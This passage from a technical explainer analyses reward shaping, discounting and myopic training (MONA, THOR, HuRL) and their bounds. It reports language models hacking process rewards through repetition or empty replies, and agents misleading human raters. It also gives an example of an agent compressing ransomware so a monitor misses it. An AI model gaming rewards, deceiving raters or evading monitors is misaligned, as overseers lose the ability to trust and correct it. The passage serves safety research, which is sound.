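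The trainers in this experiment had originally taught agents that maximized only immediate reward, and they may have adapted their feedback to suit those agents. So in the second experiment, 42 people recruited online each taught an agent that used the discount factor being tested. The agent had to cross a grid of 30 cells, and the shortest route took 19 moves. A session ended after the agent reached the goal five times or after 300 steps.

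Success fell steadily as γ rose through 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Significantly fewer agents reached the goal all five times at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) and at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) than at γ = 0. The difference at γ = 0.7 was not significant, though with only seven to ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some trainers tried to adapt, and one in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 fitted reward models contained a loop with a positive total reward.

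Knox and Stone conclude that low discount factors work best in tasks of this kind, but caution that different instructions or key values might change the result. They attribute the advantage of low discount factors to the surplus of praise. A constant surplus does no harm when γ = 0, because it raises the score of every action in a state equally, but with a long horizon it rewards the agent for each step it spends away from the goal.

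Double counting is a second reason to expect the same result, although the experiments did not separate the two. Someone who presses the reward key when the robot turns towards the exit is already rewarding what the turn will lead to. With γ = 0, a model of this feedback can serve as an estimate of each action's value. Summing the model's output over the episode counts the same expected outcomes again at every step.

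### When an advantage serves as a reward

One kind of forward-looking feedback still works when summed over steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, found it in systems that learn from human preferences. People compare two short stretches of behaviour, and developers fit a function whose sum over each stretch predicts which one people prefer. Developers usually treat this function as a reward.

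Knox and colleagues argue that people often judge the quality of the decisions instead of the reward collected so far. Such people would prefer a stretch that heads towards the goal to an equally long one that heads away from it, even if both earned the same reward. If so, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage, A\*.

Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward is safe, because it amounts to potential-based shaping with the true value V\* as the potential:

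$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[r+\gamma V^*(s')-V^*(s)\right]=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=A^*(s,a)$$

With this potential, the best actions earn 0 and all others earn less, so no loop can have a positive total and the best achievable return from any state is 0. Later rewards therefore don't affect which action is best, so an agent trained on one step at a time has the same optimal policies as one trained on the whole episode.

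A fitted function only approximates this. Preferences between stretches of equal length don't determine its zero point, because adding a constant to every step's score changes both sums by the same amount. If the best actions in a loop score 0.01 instead of 0, an agent that repeats the loop for 300 steps gains 3.

Knox and colleagues predicted that the effect of such errors would depend on the loop with the highest total. In a deterministic task without discounting, it is optimal never to finish if that total is positive, and to finish if it is negative, whether or not finishing is desirable. They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, with artificial preferences. In each run, they compared an agent that maximized the sum of the fitted advantages with one that picked the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state. The two performed the same in all but 75 runs, and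 73 of those matched the prediction. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal. The researchers could not say what determines the sign of the highest loop total, so a designer can't assume that summing is harmless.

One partial remedy is to include time after the end of the episode in the comparisons, with its reward set to zero. This gave the fitted function a reference point and moved the scores of the best actions closer to zero, but not all the way. Picking the action with the highest fitted advantage avoids the problem entirely, because adding a constant to every score does not change which one is highest.

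The paper applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT and similar systems. Their developers fitted a scoring model to human preferences between responses, then trained the language model to maximize the score of each response separately, even in conversations with several turns. This is the same as setting γ = 0 between turns, a choice that Knox and colleagues describe as unexplained. The choice makes sense if the scores are really advantages, because each score then already reflects where the response will lead the conversation.

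### Scoring the steps of a solution

Language models also take many steps within a single response, for instance when solving a mathematics problem. A *process reward model* scores each step. Early attempts to train on these scores often failed. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported severe reward hacking in which models repeated themselves to collect more reward. It proposed capping high scores, or using the difference between neighbouring steps' scores as the reward so that the total stays bounded.

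In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attributed much of the trouble to summing the step scores. They trained a process reward model on human judgements of whether individual steps were correct, then used it to train several language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. In one response, the first three steps were preliminary thinking and the next six were a flawed attempt at a solution. Summing the scores made the thinking steps more likely and the solution steps less likely, so the model could learn to think without solving the problem.

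Their alternative defines the return from a step as the lowest score from that step onwards, and gives a return of zero to steps after the worst one, so adding high-scoring steps does not raise the return. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was as follows.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores, after 80 training steps | about 30% |
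| Lowest step score | 49.3% |
| Correctness of the final answer only | 48.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training on the sum collapsed after 25 steps. The lowest-score method remained stable much longer. On one benchmark, the runs that used step scores needed about 30% as many training steps as the answers-only run to reach the same accuracy.

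However, it did not make the step scores trustworthy. Without correct answers to check against, the model began hacking the reward at around step 270, producing empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday". The process reward model gave these high scores because it scored each step without information that the response ended there. Another variant, which compared responses through an unsuitable baseline, trained the model to put everything into one very long step.

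These scores also differ from an overseer's forecast. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes scores for correctness, which rate the steps so far, from estimates of value, which predict whether the solution will succeed. Cheng and colleagues used scores for correctness, so the collapse they saw is not an example of counting the same predicted outcome repeatedly. It does show how adding up the scores rewards a model for producing more of whatever scores well, which applies to both kinds of score.

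More recent methods often reward changes in an estimate of value. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes the ideal for models that write computer-checked proofs. With the true value as the potential, the shaping term is positive while the proof remains valid, negative at the first error and zero afterwards. The true value was not available, so the paper treats this as a guide to what a good step reward looks like and claims no guarantee. *SHAPE* (2026) rewards each segment of a model's reasoning for its gain in potential, but makes the discount factor depend on the segment's length, partly to save tokens. For the invariance theorem to apply, the return would have to use the same factors.

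*Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using progress in long computing tasks. The researchers built 1,170 training tasks from hidden, fully worked-out solutions, so a program could measure after every turn how much of the task the agent had completed, from 0 to 1. The agent received a reward of 1 for submitting a correct result, plus a quarter of the change in progress at each turn. Over an episode, the per-turn rewards add up to a quarter of the final progress.

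The researchers kept this final amount instead of setting the last potential to zero, so their reward changes the objective. They chose this because their training method compares several attempts at the same task and provides no learning signal if all of them earn the same reward. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all attempts would fail in 92% of groups of eight. Partial credit makes these groups useful for training, while a correct submission still earns 1.25 and a failed attempt at most 0.25.

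They tested the alternatives by training a model with 9 billion parameters and evaluating it on a separate set of computing and mathematics tasks.

| Reward during training | Average score | Best score in five attempts | Tasks solved in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Change in progress, whole episode, compared turn by turn | 0.29 | 0.40 | 11% |
| Change in progress, whole episode, all turns compared together | 0.28 | 0.35 | 6% |
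| Current progress, γ = 0, compared turn by turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 6% |

Rewarding changes in progress gave the best results, but the advantage is small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 18 tasks, and if that was its size, 11% and 6% differ by a single task. The third row also shows that the choice of comparison mattered about as much as the form of the reward. A program measured progress against a known solution, so we can learn little from the experiment about an overseer whose forecasts may be wrong.

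The last row combines plain addition with γ = 0. Hu and colleagues report that agents trained this way produced longer runs and more often filled their context window, the limited amount of text they can process, before submitting anything. They attribute this to repeated rewards for high progress and the lack of credit for earlier actions. With γ = 0, though, repeated rewards can't add up to reinforce an earlier action, so the double counting derived above does not explain the longer runs.

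The comparison between attempts may explain them better. Training compared each turn with the same-numbered turn in other attempts, which might have made much less progress by then. An agent that had already completed 80% of a task could therefore earn an above-average reward for a turn in which it did nothing. Comparing different actions from the *same* state would remove this effect, because they would all start with the same progress.

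## Training each step on its own reward plus the forecast

Forecasts can be double counted only when training adds up rewards from at least two steps. If training reinforces each action with that step's reward alone, as MONA does, each forecast counts once, and the designer doesn't need to subtract anything to correct the total.

Farquhar and colleagues write its objective as

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\left[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\right]$$

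The *instantaneous reward*, rᴵ, is normally the base reward for the step, and rᴬ is the approval reward. Without the approval reward, the agent would be short-sighted, which is good enough for some tasks.

### Splitting episodes into single steps

With policy gradient methods, the designer only has to change the data that goes into the update:

1. Run the current policy through whole episodes and record the states, actions and rewards.
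2. Split each episode into separate episodes of one step.
3. Add the approval to each step's reward, unless the reward already contains it.
4. Run an ordinary policy gradient update on the result.

An ordinary update moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\left[G_t-b(s_t)\right]$$

The gradient ∇log π points towards parameters that make the action more likely. The bracketed term sets how far to move, and b is a baseline. After the split, the return G_t is just rᴵ + rᴬ for that step. In the test-writing task, the score for the program is therefore no longer part of the update for the tests.

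The agent still plays whole episodes. It writes its program for the tests it wrote earlier, so it learns from situations that its own actions produced. Each action is credited with its own step's reward plus the forecast, but not with the rewards that later steps actually receive.

Two details are easy to get wrong. The designer has to mark every one-step episode as finished, because many training programs add an estimate of the value still to come when an episode is cut short, and later rewards can leak back in through that estimate. Each reward must also stay attached to the right step. Heath, whose version collects episodes from four copies of the environment in parallel, wrote a test for this.

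The overseer only has to give its approval before the update, so it can take much longer to decide than an agent could wait while working. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from hand-written rules, human ratings and AI judges, but also from forecasting tournaments and entire research projects.

### Why one-step shaping gives the same agent

Over n steps, potential-based shaping changes the base return by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). For a single step from state s_t, the shaped return is

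$$r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

The agent is already in s_t when it chooses, so Φ(s_t) is the same number for every action and can't affect which one is best:

$$\arg\max_a\mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\arg\max_a\mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})\right]$$

The right-hand side is the MONA objective, with the base reward as rᴵ and the expected value of γΦ(s_{t+1}) as rᴬ. One-step training on a potential-shaped reward is therefore MONA with a state forecast. The two also match during training, because −Φ(s_t) acts as a baseline in a policy gradient update and leaves the average update unchanged.

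So the subtraction has no effect here, although it was decisive over a full episode. If a designer takes a standard shaped reward and shortens the horizon to one step, the method no longer preserves the base reward's optimal policies and instead follows the overseer.

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) had already made this connection in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, a paper on imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert. They showed that AggreVaTe, an earlier method that picks the action with the best forecast under the expert's value function, amounts to optimizing one step of a shaped task. They wanted faster learning and treated the one-step horizon as a weakness to overcome when the forecast is imperfect.

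In the test-writing example, the shaped rewards for the first step were 0.2 for thorough tests and −0.7 for easy ones. Without the subtraction, they are 1.0 and 0.1. The difference is 0.9 in both cases, and the reward of 1 that a program earns on the next step with easy tests does not affect the choice of tests.

Over a full episode, shaping cancels the forecast by subtracting it when the agent leaves the state. One-step training with the subtraction also includes −Φ(s_{t+1}) in the next step's reward, but there it lowers the reward of every possible action by the same amount. It doesn't affect the action that earned the forecast, because that action is trained only on its own step's reward.

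### How much the forecast decides

A one-step agent prefers action a to action b when

$$r(a)-r(b)>\gamma\left[\Phi(s'_b)-\Phi(s'_a)\right]$$

where s′ₐ and s′_b are the states that the two actions lead to (with averages taken if the results are random). If the immediate rewards are equal, the forecast decides alone. Otherwise the outcome depends on how large the forecasts are compared with the rewards. Multiplying every forecast by a thousand made no difference to the optimal policies under full-horizon shaping, but here it would drown out the base reward.

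As with plain addition over a full episode, the overseer's scale matters if the agent can choose when to finish. Adding the same constant to the forecast for every unfinished state doesn't change the agent's choice between two such states. But the forecast after the task ends stays at zero, so negative forecasts for unfinished states give the agent a reason to stop early.

Overconfidence can have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent has written thorough tests and can either submit its program or tidy the tests once more. Its programs pass 60% of thorough tests, so submitting earns 0.6. Tidying has no base reward, but the overseer still forecasts 0.9 afterwards, so the agent receives 0.9 for it. A one-step agent will keep tidying until the time limit, because it faces the same choice every turn. Double counting doesn't cause this, since each decision includes only one forecast.

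Subtracting the current forecast would not help, because it lowers both rewards by 0.9. But an overseer who judged the *action* could see that another round of tidying achieves nothing and refuse to approve it.

### Approval that is not a state forecast

The equivalence covers approval that depends only on the next state. In MONA, an overseer may also approve of an action because of how the agent carried it out, or because the agent explained why it would help. Farquhar and colleagues permit such explanations but warn that they can make single-step reward hacks more likely, presumably because a persuasive explanation can earn approval for a poor action.

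Heath built approval from two learned models. One predicts the probability that the agent is behaving as intended, given the time, state and action, and the other predicts the probability that it is hacking the reward, given the same inputs. The approval is the difference between these probabilities. It replaces the base reward, whereas the original objective adds approval to the base reward.

Shaping can also use potentials that depend on actions, but with one step the usual formula then works against the overseer. Its subtracted term becomes Φ(s,a), which differs between actions and no longer drops out. If Φ is exactly the policy's own Q-function, the expected reward is

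$$\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma Q^\pi(s',a')-Q^\pi(s,a)\right]=0$$

for every action, so the agent has nothing to learn from. A designer whose overseer rates actions should add those ratings directly and leave out the subtraction.

The judgements also differ in timing. Φ(s′) rates the state the agent actually reached, which may reflect luck or consequences that nobody expected. Farquhar and colleagues want the overseer to judge how good an action looks without seeing what it led to, because approval based on outcomes can bring back the multi-step hacks. If an action's results are random, a forecast made beforehand corresponds to the average of Φ(s′), as far as the overseer can estimate it.

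How strictly to apply this is open to debate. A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues describes an agent that books restaurant tables on a website and whose overseer carelessly approves a click on the wrong link. The commenter would let the overseer see the page that the click opens, because this seems safe and would prevent many simple mistakes. The approval would then be a forecast of the next state's value, as in shaping.

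The gap is often smaller for a language model whose state is the full transcript, because the next state includes its reply. But if the agent ran a command, the transcript may soon also contain the command's output. To follow the stricter rule, the designer would ask for the forecast after the reply but before the output arrives.

### What the agent has reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues argue that myopic training makes the agent indifferent to later rewards. Even an agent that can set up an undetectable hack gains nothing from doing so if the reward comes after the current step.

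The MONA paper gives the example of a computer-using agent that is trained to make a profit and discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A basic monitor scans outgoing code and penalizes the agent when it finds something malicious. With full-horizon training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the later profit reinforces that step. Under MONA, the agent would be rewarded for compressing the code only if that looked useful to the overseer at the time. The overseer doesn't need to anticipate this trick, because an unexplained extra step earns no additional approval.

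To make the argument precise, they use a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and which marks the agent's decision and the rewards it maximizes. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used such diagrams to define when an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy. Now set X to the value it would have had under some other decision d, and let the change affect the total reward U only through X. If the expected total changes for every optimal policy, the agent has an incentive to control X:

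$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d}\mid o\right]\ne\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U\mid o\right]$$

Here o stands for what the agent observes when it decides.

They proved that a diagram allows this incentive if and only if some path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward. The path is necessary because the decision can't change X unless a path connects them, and changing X can't change the total unless a path leads from X to a reward. They also showed that whenever such a path exists, one can choose the numbers in the model so that the incentive appears.

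Their example is a system that recommends posts. If it earns a reward for each click, the posts can affect its reward by changing the user's opinions, so the system may gain by making the user more emotional and easier to predict. The designer can instead reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's *original* preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but this no longer affects the reward. Farquhar and colleagues regard this design as a special case of MONA with no base reward.

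The same test gives their theorem about MONA. Under full-horizon training, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state and reward. Each of these lies on a path from the action to something the agent maximizes. Under MONA, the agent maximizes only the instantaneous reward and the approval for its current action. It can therefore have an incentive to control those two and the state its action leads to, but it has none to control any later state or reward.

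Under this result, an incentive requires a path, whatever the numbers are, but a path doesn't guarantee an incentive. In potential-based shaping, for example, each forecast lies on a path to the total reward over a full episode, but it enters the total twice with opposite signs, so changing it has no effect. If the shaping meets its usual conditions, considering both the sums and the paths gives the following results.

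| Can the agent gain by controlling it? | Shaping, full horizon | Plain addition, full horizon | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward for this step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast or approval for this step | No | Yes | Yes |
| Later base rewards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Later forecasts or approvals | No | Yes | No |

An agent can therefore exploit different things under shaping and under MONA. A fully shaped agent gains nothing overall by impressing the overseer, but it can gain from any flaw in the base reward, even if exploiting it takes many steps. A MONA agent is rewarded for making its current action look good, for example by misleading a human rater about the action's consequences, but it has no incentive to use the current step to prepare to mislead the rater later.

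The theorem depends on the diagram being correct. If the overseer looks at later results before giving approval, arrows run from those results to the approval, and the incentive to control them can return. The theorem also covers only incentives, and Everitt and colleagues note that an optimal policy may still affect a variable as a side effect, without any incentive to control it. A MONA agent's actions still affect later steps, so it may set up a hack by accident if the hack's first step happens to earn approval.

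### How well the agent can perform

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about what an agent can achieve on long tasks with a good enough forecast, even though its training drops the later rewards.

**A perfect forecast.** Let Φ be V\*, the optimal value function for the base reward. In every state, the MONA agent then picks

$$\arg\max_a\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma V^*(s')\right]=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

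A policy that always picks an action with the highest Q\* is optimal, so the MONA policy is optimal for the base reward. The forecast already contains all the planning that full-horizon training would have to do. Sun and colleagues reached the same result through reward shaping, showing that a one-step horizon is enough when V\* is the potential.

**An expert's forecast.** Now let Φ be V^π, the value function of an expert policy π that may be far from optimal. The MONA policy, μ, picks the action with the highest Q^π in every state. The best action must be at least as good as the expert's average choice, so

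$$V^\pi(s_0)\le\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[r_0+\gamma V^\pi(s_1)\right]$$

The same inequality holds in s₁, so it can replace V^π(s₁) on the right:

$$V^\pi(s_0)\le\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2V^\pi(s_2)\right]$$

Repeating this to the end of the episode leaves only the rewards that μ collects, which add up to V^μ(s₀). The MONA policy therefore does at least as well as the expert from any state.

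One way for overseers to give approval in MONA is to predict how well they would do if they finished the task themselves. If their predictions were accurate, the agent would do at least as well as they would on their own. Unlike an agent that copied them perfectly, it could do better than them wherever a single departure from their choices would help, even if they would never have thought of it.

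Both proofs assume that the agent finds the best action in every state, which real agents often don't. In the tidying example, 0.9 might be the correct forecast for an expert whose programs pass 90% of the tests. If the agent could write such a program, submitting it would earn 0.9 and tidying would have no advantage. The problem arises because the forecast is for a better programmer than the agent. Farquhar and colleagues also propose asking the overseer to forecast how useful an action will be if the *agent* carries on, which would avoid this mismatch if the overseer knows the agent's abilities.

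The cost of errors in the forecast can be worked out too. Suppose Φ is never more than ε away from V\*. For a worse action to beat the best one, the forecast must overrate the first, underrate the second, or both. Each error counts for at most γε, so the chosen action's Q\* is at most 2γε below the best. If the agent loses that much on every step, the discounted total is

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

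With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 could cause a loss of almost 2. Sun and colleagues constructed a task in which the loss is of the order of γε/(1 − γ), so the estimate is not merely cautious. They found that looking more than one step ahead reduces the loss, but for MONA a longer horizon also makes multi-step hacks possible again.

All of these results measure success by the base reward. If that reward is misspecified, a perfect forecast trains the agent to hack it. In the test-writing example, an accurate forecast of the agent's base reward would be 0.6 after thorough tests and 1 after easy ones. A MONA agent would then receive 0.7 for writing thorough tests and 1.1 for writing easy ones, the same Q-values that led the ordinary agent to cheat. Myopic training protects against this hack only because the overseer forecasts 0 for easy tests, a badly wrong prediction of the measured reward.

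The overseer should predict progress towards what the designer wants. Farquhar and colleagues did this in Camera Dropbox, a small grid game in which the agent should push one box into a hole. The base reward gives 1 for every box, and the agent can collect it twice by first blocking a camera that would otherwise end the game. For the forecast, they wrote a second reward that gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each further one, found the best policy for it, and used that policy's value function. If they had used the optimal value function of the base reward instead, the first theorem would have guaranteed that the agent blocks the camera.

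## Choosing how many steps ahead to optimize

MONA trains each action on a single step's reward, while ordinary shaping uses the rewards of the whole episode. A designer can also choose a horizon of k steps, somewhere in between. Each extra step replaces part of the overseer's forecast with rewards the agent collects, so the choice of k determines how much training depends on the overseer's judgement.

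### How quickly the forecast fades

Suppose the designer uses potential-based shaping but reinforces the action at step t with only the next k shaped rewards. The forecasts in the middle cancel, as they do over a full episode, and leave

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j}+\gamma^k\Phi(s_{t+k})-\Phi(s_t)$$

This is the objective of THOR, the method Sun and colleagues proposed. The last term is the same for every action available in s_t, so the forecast influences the choice only through γᵏΦ(s_{t+k}), its discounted value for the state at the end of the window. At k = 1, this term is the agent's only information about the future. Once the window reaches the end of the episode, the final potential is zero and the forecast no longer affects which policy is optimal.

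With γ = 0.9, the forecast's weight falls to 0.35 after ten steps. With γ = 0.99, the weight takes 69 steps to fall by half. With γ = 1, the weight stays at 1 until the window reaches the end of the episode, then drops to 0. In a 20-step episode with k = 5, the forecast has its full weight for the first 15 actions and none for the last five.

Because the fading is slow, a moderately longer horizon may change nothing. In the tidying example, the overseer forecast 0.9 for tests on which the agent's programs could earn only 0.6. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the time limit is far away. An agent that tidies throughout its k-step window receives 0.9 × 0.99ᵏ, which stays above 0.6 until k reaches 41. A 40-step agent therefore makes the same mistake as a one-step agent.

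Papers differ in how they count steps. Sun and colleagues start at s₁, so their forecast appears as γᵏΦ(s_{k+1}). Farquhar and colleagues define "M-step myopia" with a sum from step i to step i + M. This sum contains M + 1 rewards, so M = 0 would be the one-step case, yet they give MONA a horizon of 1 in their experiments. Their formula also leaves the approval undiscounted, which makes no difference if γ = 1. Other papers call one-step training a zero-horizon problem. When comparing results, it is safest to count the step rewards that reinforce an action.

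Many training programs also add up a few rewards and then use an estimate for the rest. Whether this shortens the horizon depends on where the estimate comes from. Most programs learn it from the rewards the agent later collects, so a later hack raises the estimate and reinforces the earlier action. In THOR and MONA, the value at the end of the window comes from a forecast that the agent's later rewards don't change.

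Even so, a full-horizon agent can behave like a short-horizon one early in training, as in the lava example. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* points out that PPO, a common policy gradient method, learns from single-step rewards and from sums of rewards over short stretches.

### Fading out later rewards instead of cutting them off

A designer can also shorten the horizon gradually, by lowering the discount factor. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, multiply it by a number λ between 0 and 1 and use the forecast to make up for the lost rewards:

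$$\tilde r=r+(1-\lambda)\gamma\Phi(s'),\qquad \tilde\gamma=\lambda\gamma$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step reward r + γΦ(s′), which is MONA with a state forecast. Setting it to 1 restores the original task and removes the forecast.

The method, HuRL for short, looks like plain addition with a smaller weight, but it is also potential-based shaping in another form. Take the usual shaped reward, with the original γ, and split it in two:

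$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[r+(1-\lambda)\gamma\Phi(s')\big]+\big[\lambda\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]$$

The first bracket is the HuRL reward. The second is a shaping term for discount factor λγ, so when the term is summed with that discount, the forecasts cancel and leave only −Φ(s₀). Shaping with γ and then optimizing with λγ therefore gives the HuRL objective minus Φ(s₀), which the agent can't affect.

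Here the designer deliberately makes the two discount factors differ, which earlier counted as a mistake because it leaves a sum of forecasts in the agent's total reward. The forecasts guide the agent through that sum.

HuRL's objective is also an average of the k-step objectives. If the horizon k has weight (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, then adding up all the k-step totals gives

$$\sum_{k\ge 1}(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j}+\gamma^k\Phi(s_{t+k})\right]=\sum_{j\ge 0}(\lambda\gamma)^j\left[r_{t+j}+(1-\lambda)\gamma\Phi(s_{t+j+1})\right]$$

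The average horizon is 1/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.9 corresponds to about ten steps and λ = 0.95 to about twenty.

The average doesn't show how much weight distant rewards keep, which matters to a designer worried about multi-step hacks. With a hard cut at k = 10, a reward that comes 15 steps after an action has no direct influence on it. With λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the same reward keeps a weight of about 0.18, so a large enough payoff could still make it worthwhile to set up a hack. Farquhar and colleagues prefer the hard cut for this reason.

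The equivalence holds for the objective, but an implementation can still go wrong. With λ = 0, the total from the start of the episode contains only the first step's reward, so an agent trained to maximize only that total would never learn what to do later. Cheng and colleagues therefore let the agent play episodes of the usual length and lower the discount factor only inside the update, which treats every state the agent visits as a starting point. They also recommend their form of the reward over the shaped one because it keeps values within the range of the original task if the forecasts are also in that range.

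The idea of shaping first and then lowering the discount factor goes back to Andrew Ng, the first author of the 1999 theorem. According to Sun and colleagues, a result in his 2003 dissertation suggests that a designer who shapes with a potential close to the optimal value function can lower the discount factor without losing much.

### What a wrong forecast costs

If the forecast is exactly V\*, the shaped reward equals the optimal advantage on average, so the optimal policies are the same whether the horizon is k = 1, k = 10 or the whole episode.

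Now suppose the forecast is off by up to ε. For k = 1, the loss can be of the order of γε/(1 − γ), as the previous section showed. For longer horizons, Sun and colleagues prove that it is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^k}$$

The proof compares the agent's path with the best path, one window of k steps at a time. The rewards inside a window are real, so the only source of error is the forecast at its end. That forecast may be up to ε too high on the agent's path and up to ε too low on the best path, so the agent loses at most 2γᵏε in the first window. Each later window starts k steps after the previous one, so its loss is discounted by another factor of γᵏ. The total loss is at most 2γᵏε(1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + …) = 2γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ).

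The proof assumes that a single policy is the best k-step choice from every state. The paper's example for the one-step case shows how this can fail. In terms of rewards, the agent can travel on an upper road with reward 0 per step or a lower road with reward −1 per step, and each time it chooses the road for the next step. The forecast value is about −0.5 for both roads but slightly higher for the lower one. A one-step agent therefore always takes the lower road and, with γ = 0.9, loses 9 in total.

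A two-step agent on the upper road plans to stay for one step and then switch, because the penalty for switching falls just outside its window. If it plans again after the first step, it again chooses to stay for one step and then switch. No single policy can follow both plans. If the agent completes each plan before making another, it changes road at every step after the first. It is then on the lower road every other step and loses about 4.3, which is what the bound allows. If it replans at every step, it never leaves the upper road and loses nothing.

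Replanning happens to help here, but its general guarantee is weaker. An agent that plans k steps ahead and takes only the first one acts like a one-step agent whose forecast error has shrunk to γᵏ⁻¹ε. Putting this error into the one-step bound from the previous section gives 2γᵏε/(1 − γ). The table shows both results for γ = 0.9. Multiplying either of the last two columns by 2ε gives the largest possible loss.

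| Horizon k | Weight of the forecast, γᵏ | Whole plans, γᵏ/(1 − γᵏ) | New plan at every step, γᵏ/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Without discounting, an agent that carries out whole plans can lose up to 2ε in every window except the last, which uses no forecast because it ends with the episode. In a 20-step episode, the total loss is at most 38ε for k = 1, 6ε for k = 5 and zero for k = 20.

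Like the one-step results, these bounds measure loss by the base reward. In the test-writing task, the overseer's "wrong" forecast of 0 after easy tests protects the agent from the hack, so a bound that shrinks as k grows means that the agent's return must get closer to the hack's. A designer who trusts the overseer more than the base reward should therefore prefer the smaller values of k in the table's upper rows. But the figures in those rows only limit how much the agent might lose, so they don't guarantee that a short-horizon agent will avoid the hack.

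### Errors that matter more than others

A single number ε treats all errors alike. Cheng and colleagues show that overestimates are generally more harmful than underestimates. They call a forecast *improvable* if every state offers at least one action that lives up to it:

$$\max_a\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\Phi(s')\right]\ge\Phi(s)$$

The value function of any policy passes this test. With an improvable forecast, their limit on the loss depends only on how much the forecast underestimates the states that an *optimal* policy would visit. The overconfident forecast in the tidying example fails the test whenever γ is below 1, because submitting the program gives 0.6 and tidying gives 0.9γ, both less than the forecast value of 0.9.

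The slope of a forecast can also matter more than its level. Cheng and colleagues placed an agent in a row of ten cells and used the values of two poor policies as forecasts. One policy moved at random, and the other was short-sighted but earned more from the starting cell. The random policy's values still made the better forecast, because they rose and fell along the row in the same way as V\*. The agent found the optimal policy with this forecast even when λ was 0.5 or less, whereas with the short-sighted policy's values it failed at λ = 0.5 and succeeded only as λ approached 1. An overseer who would perform the task badly may therefore still judge well which states are better than others.

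In the worst case, a horizon that is one step too short loses all the reward. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, constructs a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a good path and a decoy. Neither path gives any reward for k steps, and on the next step the good path gives the maximum reward. If the step-by-step score is slightly higher for the decoy, an agent that looks k steps ahead picks the decoy every time and earns nothing. With 101 steps and k = 9, it misses ten rewards, all of which it would have seen by looking one step further.

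If the payoff comes from a hack, the same construction shows how optimizing one step further can do harm. An agent that optimizes k steps ahead and follows the overseer's preference for the other path never gets the payoff, but if it optimizes k + 1 steps ahead, it can get the payoff every time.

### Why a shorter horizon speeds up learning

THOR and HuRL shorten the horizon because credit assignment makes long tasks slow to learn, not to prevent reward hacking. Both assume that the base reward is correct.

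*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) explains the benefit of shaping in terms of the delay before informative rewards. Its *reward horizon* measures how many decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. Formally, a task has a reward horizon of H if two conditions hold. First, from any state on the optimal path, solving only the next H steps must reveal the best first action, with a small allowed chance of error. Second, the difference between the best plan and its rivals must be large enough, relative to the noise, for the agent to detect in a reasonable number of attempts.

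They then described an algorithm that tries every plan of length H from each state it needs to understand. With two actions and predictable results, that means 1,024 plans for H = 10 and more than a billion for H = 30. The learning time grows exponentially with H, but it depends on the size of the *critical region*, the states that a good policy is likely to visit, rather than on the total number of states in the task. Bahrpeyma lists this as one of only a few explanations, all partial, of why shaping is useful and not just harmless.

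Laud and DeJong tested the idea with ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They gave the agent the same shaping signal at different intervals, averaged over the actions since it was last given. The table shows how many episodes passed before the walker first covered an average of 11 metres, over ten runs.

| When the agent received the shaping reward | Episodes needed |
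|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

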